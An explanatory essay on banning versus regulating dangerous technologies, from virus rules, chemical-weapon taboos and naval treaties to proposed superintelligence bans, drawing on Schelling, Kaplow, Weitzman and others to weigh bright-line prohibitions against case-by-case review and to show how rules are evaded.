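# Banning or Regulating Dangerous Technologies: Categorical Prohibitions, Bright-Line Rules and Their Weaknesses

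## What is the difference between banning a dangerous technology and regulating it?

A ban forbids a whole class of things or activities, including harmless ones. Regulation lets the activity continue under conditions that an authority checks. Governments have used both on dangerous technologies, and legislators and companies now disagree about which suits artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the United States to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking, though proposed laws define it differently. The bill they unveiled in September 2026 faces long odds in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Others would rather have outsiders test advanced AI and have the government license it or block its release.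 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed testing and blocking powers modelled on aviation safety in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Five rules for one virus

One example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose researchers isolate a virus that spreads through the air and kills a third of the people it infects. A legislature could respond with any of the following rules, none of which comes from an actual statute.

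1. Ban: no one may make, keep, sell or use the virus for any purpose.
2. Moratorium: no one may make, keep, sell or use the virus until the health ministry has published containment rules for it.
3. Licensing: only a laboratory with a licence may keep the virus, and the ministry grants licences to laboratories that meet set conditions on equipment, staff and record-keeping.
4. Case-by-case regulation: a laboratory may propose any experiment with the virus, and a board approves or refuses each one after weighing its risks against its likely value.
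5. Liability: anyone may work with the virus, and whoever lets it escape pays for the harm.

Each successive option on the list moves the decision later and gives it to a different body. Under the ban, the legislature decides once, for everybody. A ministry decides about laboratories, and a board decides about experiments. Under liability, a court decides, but only after the virus has escaped and people have brought claims.

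A moratorium is a ban that ends on a date or when stated conditions are met. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a moratorium bill in the U.S. Senate that would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The halt would have no set end date, so it would be permanent if Congress never passed such a law.

Licences differ in whom they cover. The virus licence covers a laboratory, as a medical licence covers a doctor. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) surveys several American AI bills. One of them, the Frontier Act, would license the independent organizations that assess AI companies and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

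### Bright lines, standards and thresholds

Rules differ in how a breach is established, as well as in how much they forbid. A breach of a bright-line rule, such as "no laboratory may keep more than ten millilitres of the virus", can be established from a plain fact with little judgement. A standard, such as "laboratories must handle the virus with reasonable care", leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or official decides what a standard required afterwards. A laboratory can know in advance whether it complies with a bright-line rule, but the ten-millilitre limit would prohibit a careful laboratory from keeping eleven millilitres while allowing a careless one to keep nine.

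In September 2026, American senators were negotiating a draft standard that would let the commerce secretary ask AI developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reprinted in Ya Libnan, 2026).

The ten millilitres in the example are a threshold, the quantity at which a rule begins to apply. For AI, the threshold usually proposed is an amount of computing used in training, the process in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data. This computing is counted in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Amodei's proposal would require a qualified third party to test models trained with more than a certain amount of computing.

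A statute can contain a number and still set a standard rather than a bright-line rule. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only when officials could foresee an imminent disaster that would cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* (2026). Anyone can measure ten millilitres, but to apply the billion-dollar figure, an evaluator has to forecast what a model would do in the world and a judge has to accept the forecast.

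A ban also does not always draw a bright line. Nobody could apply a ban on "unduly dangerous research" without judgement, whereas a lenient rule that lets every laboratory keep up to ten millilitres of a substance does draw one.

### What a ban can cover

A legislature that decides to ban the virus still has to choose which activity to forbid: research, development, possession, sale or use.

A ban on use alone leaves stockpiles legal. The standard example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. A government can comply with such a rule for decades while stockpiling the weapons. A ban on possession allows inspectors to find violations before the weapons are used.

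Banning the sale of a dangerous virus stops people from buying it but doesn't stop a laboratory from growing its own. Sales controls are therefore better suited to precursors, the materials and tools needed to make the dangerous thing, when only a few firms can supply them. The Harvard biologist George Church proposed such controls for DNA synthesizers, machines that assemble genetic material to order. Under his proposal, as described in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), manufacturers would sell the machines only to approved laboratories, fit them with electronic locators and program them not to make dangerous pathogens.

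A ban on development or research applies earlier still, and it reaches people who have not yet made anything dangerous. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), the law professor Glenn Reynolds accepted that a government may regulate research for safety, for instance by requiring that nothing can escape from the laboratory. He thought it dubious for a government to regulate research in order to prevent the knowledge itself, partly because the US Constitution protects free speech. Narrower bans do not restrict knowledge, so a law against keeping a virus does not cover a file that describes it. In 2005 the computer scientist Bill Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who disagreed about most of this subject, jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome as a recipe for bioterrorism.

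For AI, much of the choice is between banning a system's training and banning its release. A ban on release still lets the developer build the system and run it internally.

### How a ban turns into regulation, and the reverse

A licensing requirement works as a ban if nobody can obtain the licence. If a health ministry demands a level of containment that no laboratory can reach, or never processes applications, all work on a virus stops even though no legislator voted to stop it. But the ministry can let the work restart by relaxing its own conditions, whereas only the legislature can repeal a statutory ban.

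Bans become more like regulation as soon as they acquire exemptions. Hughes points out that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax or Ebola would also hold back vaccines and antibiotics against them. A legislature that wants the vaccines has to write an exception, and somebody must then act as a regulator, deciding which applicants are really making vaccines, inspecting them, and withdrawing permission from those who are not. Reynolds expected a similar office to develop even around a ban without exemptions, because researchers working near the forbidden area would want approval in advance. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), a bill summary published by Sanders and Casar, includes such an office from the start, in the form of a cabinet-level agency that would monitor advanced systems, enforce the prohibition and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

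In the 1970s, when biologists first learned to move genes between species, they went from a moratorium to regulation in about two years. In 1974 leading researchers published a letter calling for a moratorium on experiments that might create deadly bacteria or viruses. Their colleagues generally observed it, though no law required them to, until a conference at Asilomar in California worked out detailed guidelines in 1975. The following year those guidelines became official rules for research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The rules loosened as researchers gained experience. According to Reynolds, many companies that the rules didn't cover still voluntarily submitted work for NIH review.

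### Joy, Reynolds and Hughes

The dispute over superintelligence repeats much of an argument from the 2000s over the dangers of technologies such as molecular nanotechnology, the construction of objects atom by atom. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started that argument with an essay in *Wired* (2000). He worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. Some people proposed defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that such a powerful shield would be as dangerous as the thing it guarded against.

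He also considered liability in a footnote, citing a 1989 paper by David Forrest. If developers had to pay for all the damage they caused, whether or not they were at fault, none could cover the destruction of the biosphere, so in theory none should ever begin, and full liability would amount to a ban. In practice, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and a company with little to lose may go ahead. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article of October 2026, applies the same reasoning to AI. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe. The article concludes that the state has to act beforehand, through licensing, independent testing and the legal power to halt an activity.

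Joy went further and called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but little to copy, so a country that develops them makes it easier for its enemies to get them. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult, especially where the forbidden activity is hard to tell from the legitimate one. Nuclear tests left radioactivity that others could measure, but commercial research leaves no such trace, and Joy expected that inspecting it would require companies to give up some secrecy and individuals some privacy.

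Kurzweil replied within months. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, held that these developments were inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

Reynolds, three years later, laid out a range running from prohibition to no regulation at all and examined three positions on it. Prohibition, he argued, faces four problems:

- Definition. A ban on finished "assemblers", the tiny machines that would do the building, would exempt most of the research leading up to them. A wider ban would sweep in chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology.
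- Concealment. The main tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves, with no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant for inspectors to look for.
- Bureaucracy. The demand for advance approvals would slow legitimate research without stopping the illicit kind.
- Perfection. A ban that stopped 99.999% of research but missed a few secret state projects would, he thought, do as much harm as no ban, and would hand the technology to the worst actors.

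An episode in Germany bears out the worry about definition. In 2006 dozens of people reported injuries from inhaling a bathroom cleaner called "Magic Nano", and some activist groups demanded an immediate worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. The product turned out to contain none, as Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott recount in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*

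The argument from perfection is weaker, because it also counts against regulation, which Reynolds prefers. A government that defies a ban will also defy a safety guideline. Reynolds argues that regulation, unlike a ban, lets law-abiding countries keep enough expertise to build countermeasures. The value of that expertise depends on whether defence against the technology is possible, which Joy doubted.

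Reynolds's second option was to confine nanotechnology to secret military programmes. The precedent was the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information was secret from the moment anyone discovered it. In one case he retells, a small company with no government contracts tried to patent an invention and learned that it included a classified concept for producing fissionable material. The company's staff lost access to the invention until they passed a security investigation. Reynolds expected secrecy to push other researchers underground and to make the military's work less safe because fewer people would examine it.

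The remaining option was modest regulation, and Reynolds relied on the NIH guidelines to support it. The epidemics that early critics feared never came, and a new industry grew up. But Reynolds also reports that the fears were overblown. Light rules will look good wherever the hazard turns out to be small, so we can't tell from the NIH record how well they would have worked if the hazard had been as bad as people imagined.

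James Hughes, of Trinity College in Connecticut, took a position between the two. He agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and potentially apocalyptic, but rejected bans because they "cannot and will not be implemented". He argued that governments had never managed to prohibit nuclear or biological technology outright, since both have peaceful uses. A ban would also stop those who obeyed it from doing defensive research, and after 1972 the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme despite having signed the treaty against such weapons. Hughes also gave more weight than Joy to the possibility that the technologies might protect people from natural plagues and asteroid impacts.

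Joy and Hughes were partly arguing about different bans. Joy's precedent was a ban on a class of weapon, which left vaccine laboratories open, while Hughes was responding to a ban on entire fields. Joy contributed to the confusion by moving from weapons to "certain kinds of knowledge" within a few pages.

Hughes wanted global regulation instead of bans, with international agencies that could inspect laboratories, monitor scientific publications and track equipment, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He expected opponents of regulation to see little difference between this and a blanket ban on research. He also conceded that calls for such agencies might sound as "quixotic" as calls to abandon the technologies. His main complaint about bans was that governments would never adopt them, and his own proposal could face the same objection, since by his account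 the United States and Russia had refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear facilities.

Governments neither banned nanotechnology nor created a global inspectorate for it. By 2009, Marchant and colleagues assumed that governments would regulate the field and asked only when and how. They worried more that the law would fall behind the technology, and suggested that any statute include an expiry date or a required periodic review.

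## Why might a clear prohibition work better than case-by-case rules?

A ban is cruder than regulation because it stops harmless activity along with the dangerous kind, but a crude rule can have practical advantages. Rivals can agree on it without much discussion, outsiders can see when somebody breaks it, and officials have less discretion for companies to influence. In time, people may also come to see breaking it as shameful. Whether a ban has any of these advantages depends on the technology.

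### "No gas" and "some gas"

The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas on each other's troops. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) treated this restraint as a largely unspoken agreement and asked why it took that form.

Suppose both sides in a war would rather fight without gas than with unlimited gas, but they cannot negotiate. Each has to guess which limit the other has in mind. They might allow gas only against soldiers, only for defending forces, or only after a warning, and some of these limits might be fairer than a complete prohibition. But a general who chooses "defenders only" has no reason to think the enemy has chosen the same limit, and even if they have, the two sides could disagree over whether a counter-attack counts as defence. "No gas" leaves nothing to interpret, so each side can expect the other to choose it.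 Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, and he concluded that unspoken limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, because no particular degree stands out from those close to it.

Intermediate limits are also hard to restore after a breach. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling asked why a country that may use ten nuclear weapons should not use eleven. Once it has destroyed one bridge with them, he argued, a second target looks almost as compelling. The American defence official Paul Nitze made a similar point about a memo in which Schelling had proposed limited nuclear strikes as a signal during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Nitze argued that three weapons might bring six in reply and then twelve, until one side decided to strike first with everything. Gavin (2026),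 in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, presents this as the flaw in Schelling's advice to President Kennedy, though Schelling's 1960 book had raised much the same concern.

Schelling proposed a thought experiment in which several people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize only if all their answers match. He predicted that people who proposed anything other than a simple, all-or-nothing limit would match few others, if any. He reported no results and accepted that the exercise would not prove which limits would hold in a war.

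A focal point can only help people choose among outcomes that are already stable. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates this with a game in which two players each receive 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player receives 40 and the other receives nothing. A player who expects friendliness would lose 10 by being aggressive, and a player who expects aggression would lose 20 by being friendly. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and anything that makes one more conspicuous, including a simple rule, can decide which occurs.

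If the 40 becomes 60, each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, and even a clear ban won't keep them friendly. A developer who expects the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage is in something like this second game. One who expects to lose control of it is closer to Myerson's original game, where a clear ban could hold once everybody believed the others would keep it. With gas, the threat of retaliation kept the reward for cheating low. Schelling thought the Geneva Protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, but did not by itself explain their restraint.

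The argument is also weaker for treaties than for unspoken bargains. Schelling acknowledged that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Countries in the Second World War largely kept to a detailed Red Cross code that covered the treatment of prisoners and the markings on hospital roofs. They had worked out the details beforehand, and each wanted to protect its own captured soldiers. So simplicity matters most where governments distrust each other too much to negotiate, or where events move too fast for negotiation.

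Gavin argues more broadly that Schelling relied on a simplistic history of how wars begin and underrated the danger that an enemy would misread a signal. This criticism weakens Schelling's advice on threats more than his point about gas, because if governments often misread each other, they have more reason to choose a limit that is hard to misread.

### Violations that a passer-by can see

Economists usually prefer taxing a harmful activity to forbidding it, because a tax lets the people who value the activity most carry on and pay. Governments often forbid it anyway. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, attribute this to the cost of enforcement. Their example is the American "blue laws" that prohibit liquor sales on Sundays. If the government taxed Sunday sales instead, shops could record them as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to check the accounts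 to find out. Under a prohibition, the inspector only has to drive past, and any neighbour who sees the shop open can call the police.

In the model, an enforcer gains an amount A from convicting a violator. A might be a promotion for an official or a quieter street for a neighbour. Proving any violation in court costs c. Discovering an unpaid tax costs a further K, while discovering a breach of the prohibition costs nothing. Suppose c is 2 and K is 5.

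- If A is 10, enforcers will pursue tax cheats, since the total cost is only 7. The tax is then the better policy, because it keeps the firms whose output is worth more than the harm they do and drives out the rest.
- If A is 4, nobody bothers to look for unpaid tax, but reporting an open shop still pays. The prohibition closes the whole industry, including the firms worth keeping. That is still an improvement, because the model assumes that the industry as a whole does more harm than good when nobody restrains it.
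- If A is 1, nobody enforces either rule.

A licence has the same weakness as a tax, because neighbours can see that a factory is running but can't tell whether it is producing more than its licence allows. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives a related example from open-pit mining. Nobody can easily measure how much pollution seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed a required piece of equipment.

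The advantage disappears when violations are hard to see. Ford (2019), in *Rules, Norms, and Community*, a speech he gave as a US assistant secretary of state, argued that traditional arms control could not work for cyber weapons because they are often just software, which anyone can copy or store almost anywhere, and their owners hide them until they use them. He also expected any agreement on specific tools to be out of date almost immediately. He preferred shared norms of responsible behaviour, which deal with the effects of an attack and so don't need rewriting for each new tool. A ban on very large data centers would be close to the liquor shop case, while a ban on a type of program that could run in any data center would be closer to Ford's.

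Exemptions also make violations harder to spot. If a shop may sell beer but not whisky on Sundays, an inspector has to go inside to check, rather than drive past to see whether it is open. Exceptions that reduce a ban's drawbacks, such as permission for vaccine research, can therefore remove part of the reason for having the ban.

### Lobbying and dependence on the regulated

A board that approves projects one at a time gives every applicant a chance to press for approval. Weitzman noted in passing that an executive agency setting pollution charges would be more flexible than a legislature setting quantities, but perhaps more likely to give in to special interests. He also observed that often only the producer knows its true costs, and that producers have a reason to distort what they tell the planner. A board reviewing an AI project would be in a similar position, since much of what it knew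 about the system would come from the company seeking approval.

Discretion also makes it harder to detect a regulator who does favours for the companies it oversees. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that superiors and judges can check an enforcer's work more easily when the rule is a bright line. If Sunday trading is banned and a shop opens anyway without being fined, the inspector has to explain why. But if an inspector finds a company's precautions "reasonable", a superior can't easily tell whether that was an honest judgement or a favour.

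Export controls on missiles show that a strict-sounding rule can still leave room for argument. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an arrangement among governments to limit exports of missiles and their parts. Its toughest provision, which covers systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, is a "strong presumption of denial" that an exporter can overcome with convincing evidence. Ford describes the regime as a community of like-minded states that relies on its members' judgement and good faith, in which each government judges its own exports and faces no penalty for a wrong decision. A manufacturer can therefore argue for each sale, which it could not do under a flat prohibition.

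But companies also lobby over bans. They can try to influence the definition while legislators are drafting it, ask for exemptions and later campaign for repeal. Some may even want the ban. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that established firms favour limits on quantity because these keep out competitors. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that this cannot explain Sunday closing laws, which affect all sellers equally. It could well explain a ban that exempts companies already in the business, though. A ban gives companies fewer occasions to lobby but raises the stakes of each. It protects the public best when the legislature is harder to influence than the agency would have been, which varies by country.

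### Stigma

In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) asks why chemical weapons in particular came to seem morally illegitimate. Price's answer is partly legal. People once argued openly over whether gas was less humane than other weapons. In a later book, quoted in E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, Price argues that legal prohibitions made it increasingly unacceptable to reopen that debate, until the taboo served as "its own rationale".

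A government that uses a forbidden weapon usually denies it, and the denial reinforces the taboo by showing others that the weapon is shameful. Case-by-case regulation cannot easily produce this effect, because every approval is an official statement that the activity can be acceptable.

Evidence from Syria supports part of this. In 2013 the country suffered the first large-scale chemical attack in twenty-five years, and both sides in its civil war denied responsibility. Price (2013), in *Taboo or not taboo*, argued that the denials and the international outcry had strengthened the norm against chemical weapons. The denials suggest that both sides expected admitting responsibility to harm them. But somebody had still used the gas, and if compliance and denied violations both strengthen a taboo, very little can count as evidence that it is weak. A government that used gas openly and defended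 the decision would be a clearer sign of weakness.

A legislature also cannot create a stigma just by passing a law. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price attributes the taboo on gas more to history than to international law. Over the twentieth century the public grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombing but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas, and each year that gas went unused made its use harder to imagine. Nuclear weapons acquired a similar stigma without any general treaty against their use. In the first decade after 1945 the United States often faced opponents that could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why it did not use its own.

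Schelling thought that governments could deliberately strengthen or weaken such a tradition. He expected even long talks about suspending nuclear tests to help set nuclear weapons apart from other weapons. A government that wanted to use them freely could instead get people used to nuclear explosives by moving earth with them in construction projects. By the same reasoning, a stigma will be harder to establish for a technology with everyday uses. People who rely on AI at work would have to start seeing superintelligence as a different kind of thing rather than a better version of what they already have.

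### Rules for a few unusual projects

Kaplow, who distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided, also compared the effort each requires. A rule usually takes more effort to write, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what it should require. A standard takes less effort to write but more to use, because everyone subject to it has to predict how a court will apply it, and the court then has to decide.

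The saving from using a rule instead of a standard grows with the number of similar cases. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time it is applied, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. The two cost the same at 30 cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. Speed limits easily pass this test because millions of drivers do much the same thing every day. Advanced AI may not, because a few companies run a few very large projects and their methods change from one to the next. On Kaplow's reasoning, this counts in favour of a standard.

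A ban on building anything of a given kind is easy to write because legislators don't have to study which projects deserve permission. But without that study, they forbid projects that they might have allowed. Kaplow distinguishes how simple a law is from when lawmakers settle its content. They can write a detailed rule or a very simple standard, so a ban need not be over-broad merely because they settle its content in advance. To add that detail, though, they have to do the research that a simple ban let them skip.

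Kaplow's other finding gives more support to a ban. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than to follow a standard whose content is decided after they act. If the harm is irreversible, a court's explanation of what "reasonable care" meant comes too late. This is a good argument against relying on courts alone, but a much weaker one against a licensing board, which also decides before anyone acts.

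### Prices, quantities and catastrophes

In his main result, Weitzman compares two ways of controlling something such as pollution. A government can set a price, such as a tax on each tonne, and let companies decide how much to emit, or it can fix the quantity. If it knew all the costs and benefits, it could reach the same outcome either way. In practice it is unsure what reducing pollution will cost, so both methods will miss the ideal outcome, and Weitzman worked out which comes closer.

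He measured the good being produced, here clean air, and wrote the advantage of prices over quantities as

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

where σ² is the uncertainty about marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit. C″ measures how fast marginal cost rises as the air gets cleaner. B″ measures how the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Quantities are better when Δ is negative, which happens when benefits curve more sharply than costs. A river that is just clean enough for swimming is such a case, since a little more pollution makes it useless to swimmers.

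The formula is asymmetric. With σ² set at 1, quantities have an advantage of 1.5 when B″ is −4 and C″ is 1, but prices have an advantage of only about 0.09 when B″ is −1 and C″ is 4. Weitzman concluded that prices can go disastrously wrong more often than quantities can, so a cautious planner will often prefer to fix the quantity.

Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities applies to bans only by analogy. A ban fixes the quantity at zero, whereas Weitzman's planner chooses the best quantity, and a board that reviews projects is not charging a price. The comparison still suggests that direct control is worth some loss of flexibility when a small overshoot would be catastrophic. But Weitzman also found that prices become more favorable relative to quantity controls as the number of independent producers with different costs increases, because a single price leads each producer to adjust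 to its own circumstances.

Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested the idea about catastrophes using a model of the climate and the world economy with more than a thousand combinations of uncertain conditions. When damage rose gradually, the best tax on emissions produced gains of nearly $350 billion, compared with $70 billion for the best quantity limit. When he assumed that damage would rise steeply beyond three degrees of warming, quantity limits did better in some cases, but never by more than 10%. Either policy was far better than doing nothing.

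Quantity limits did no better, because they controlled emissions while the catastrophe depended on temperature. The link between the two was uncertain, so even a strict limit could not guarantee safety. Pizer also showed that if nobody knows where the danger begins, expected damage again appears to rise gradually, and the argument for a quantity limit is much weaker. Both problems are likely to arise with AI, because computing power is only a precursor of dangerous capability and nobody knows how capable a system must be to be dangerous.

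Weitzman's theorem also assumes that uncertainty about costs and damages can be expressed as probabilities, as Hill (2024) notes in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*. For a technology that does not yet exist, any such probabilities would be largely guesses.

### A hundred projects

An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. Out of 100 proposed projects, 98 are safe and would each yield a benefit of 5. The other 2 would each cause a loss of L, and nobody can tell for certain which projects are which.

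Suppose a review board considers 98 safe projects, each worth 5, and 2 dangerous ones, each of which would cause a loss of L if it went ahead. The board stops 90% of the dangerous projects and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. On average, 88.2 safe projects go ahead, worth 441 in total, along with 0.2 dangerous ones, so the net value of review is 441 − 0.2L. A ban that everyone obeys yields 0 because nothing goes ahead, so it is better than review when L is greater than 2,205.

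Suppose that a share e of the dangerous projects evades the ban. The expected loss is then 2eL, and the ban is better only if e is below 0.1 − 220.5/L. This limit is about 7.8% when L is 10,000. It rises towards 10% as L grows but never reaches it, because the review board misses 10% of dangerous projects.

| Loss per dangerous project (L) | Review | Ban, all obey | Ban, 5% evade | Ban, 10% evade |
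|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 241 | 0 | −100 | −200 |
| 10,000 | −1,559 | 0 | −1,000 | −2,000 |
| 100,000 | −19,559 | 0 | −10,000 | −20,000 |

The main objection to a ban is that it loses all of the 490 that the safe projects would have produced without any rules, in order to stop two projects out of a hundred. If L is 1,000, that loss is too large to justify the ban, even if everyone obeys it. Better reviewing also quickly weakens the case for a ban. A board that caught 99% of the dangerous projects, with the same errors on safe ones, would do better than a perfectly obeyed ban until L passed 22,050.

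An overly broad ban wastes benefits, so legislators could try to draw it more narrowly. Suppose the new definition covers both dangerous projects and only 20 of the safe ones. The remaining 78 safe projects yield 390, and if everyone obeys the ban, it does better than the original review once L exceeds 255. But if the definition covers only one of the dangerous projects, and nobody reviews the projects outside it, the result is 390 − L, which is worse than review at any value of L. A ban that is too narrow can therefore be more dangerous than having a board review every project.

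The example leaves out the cost of running the board. It also treats the safe projects as independent of the dangerous ones, although some safe projects might produce defences that reduce L. It holds the board's error rates constant, whereas a real board might learn from experience or fall under the influence of the companies it reviews. Finally, it adds losses together as if society could absorb them one after another. If a single failure would destroy everything, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one dangerous project gets through review, which is 19% if the board's two decisions are independent.

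The most important omission is evasion of review. The 7.8% limit assumes that dangerous projects can hide from a ban but all submit to review. A developer willing to break a ban might well avoid the review board too. If the same share of dangerous projects evades either system, those projects do equal harm under both, and the ban remains better at L = 10,000 until that share reaches about 78%. The comparison therefore depends mainly on how much more evasion a ban provokes than a review would.

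## How do developers and states get around a strict rule?

A developer can evade a ban by hiding a forbidden project, but one with good lawyers can often find a lawful way to do nearly the same thing. Critics call a rule that can be bypassed this way a "regulatory Maginot line", after the fortifications France built along its border with Germany before the Second World War. In May 1940, Germany's main armoured force went around the main fortifications by driving through the Ardennes forest to the north.

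The comparison to the Maginot Line is a little unfair to the French. Their planners wanted the fortifications to push any invasion into Belgium, where French troops would advance to meet it, and that part worked. But they assumed an army could cross the Ardennes only slowly, and left the area weakly defended. A rule that closes the most obvious route can also be useful, as long as the government watches the others.

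Lawyers have also criticised detailed regulation by comparing it to the Maginot Line. Ramirez (2011), in *Dodd-Frank as Maginot Line*, made the comparison with the American law that tightened banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. Ramirez expected the law to prevent another crisis that began with risky mortgages, but to do little about one that began with some other kind of debt. It would also use up resources, encourage complacency and lead bankers to plan around its prohibitions. Roe (2013), in *Clearinghouse Overconfidence*, criticised a part of the same law that moved many risky trades into clearinghouses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and pay if one of them fails. Roe argued that this mostly shifts losses onto other institutions, whose collapse might do as much damage, and this can happen without anyone breaking the rules.

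The objection works equally well against bans. Leahy and Alfour use it in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* against a ban on new data centers in the United States, although they want a worldwide ban on superintelligence and write for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for one.

Companies often have good reason to look for ways around a strict rule. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) studied how firms might respond to the European Union's AI Act, which puts heavier duties on riskier systems. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for a single system, while fines for breaking the law run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. A company can therefore save money if it legally avoids the requirements, but it risks losing far more if it breaks them. They use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of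 a law but defeats its purpose. Because the AI Act is new, they found little documented avoision of it so far and relied largely on precedents from other fields. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats such behaviour as a normal response to competition, and warns that a rule can appear to succeed while the harm returns in another form.

### Cruisers, warheads and refrigerants

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that each of five navies could have. For cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that protected trade routes, it limited the size of each ship to 10,000 tons and its guns to eight inches, but not the number of ships. Most existing cruisers were smaller than that, but navies did not want to face a rival's 10,000-ton cruiser with a 6,000-ton one, so all five treated the limit as a target and built up to it.

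*Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (Ford, 2021) describes the cruiser race that followed. Britain and the United States tried to stop it in 1927 but could not agree on guns for the smaller cruisers or on the number and tonnage of the larger ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set totals, allowing 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. It counted a cruiser as light if its guns were no larger than 6.1 inches. Japan then built four large "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, and replaced those guns with eight-inch ones after the treaty lapsed.

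ICLE's *Regulatory Tripwires*, a white paper on American financial rules, argues that fixed cutoffs for a bank's size create "compliance cliffs" that distort what firms do. A bank just below the cutoff has a reason to stop growing, even if growing would not make it riskier.

A second way around a limit is to improve something it doesn't count. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. It did not limit warheads, and engineers had already learned to fit several on one missile, each aimed at a different target. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, so their silos could launch 1,650 warheads. It also armed 31 submarines with missiles that usually carried about ten warheads each. Each submarine had 16 tubes, so 496 tubes held nearly 5,000 warheads. The Soviet Union later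 deployed 308 of its largest missiles with up to ten warheads each.

All of this was allowed under SALT I, and the negotiators had expected it. The United States had begun deploying multiple warheads in 1970 and did not want to give up its lead. Ford observes that the agreements of the early 1970s mainly limited the scale of the arsenals rather than the type of weapon. Better drafting alone could not have fixed the gap in SALT I, because the gap was a political choice.

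In 2022 American export controls set a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on how fast advanced chips sold to China could exchange data with other chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, designed one chip for the Chinese market that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second and another at 300. Both kept considerable computing ability, which the limit on data exchange did not restrict.

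Substitution is different because the forbidden thing does disappear. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Over a century, a tonne of the HFC most common in car air conditioners traps roughly 1,400 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with about 10,900 times for the CFC it replaced. The switch therefore reduced both ozone damage and warming per tonne, but HFCs became a serious problem because the world kept buying more refrigerators and air conditioners.

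Other substitutes keep more of the original risk. Yew and colleagues write that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead. The resulting plants had similar qualities but fell outside the legal definition.

### Research whales and paused viruses

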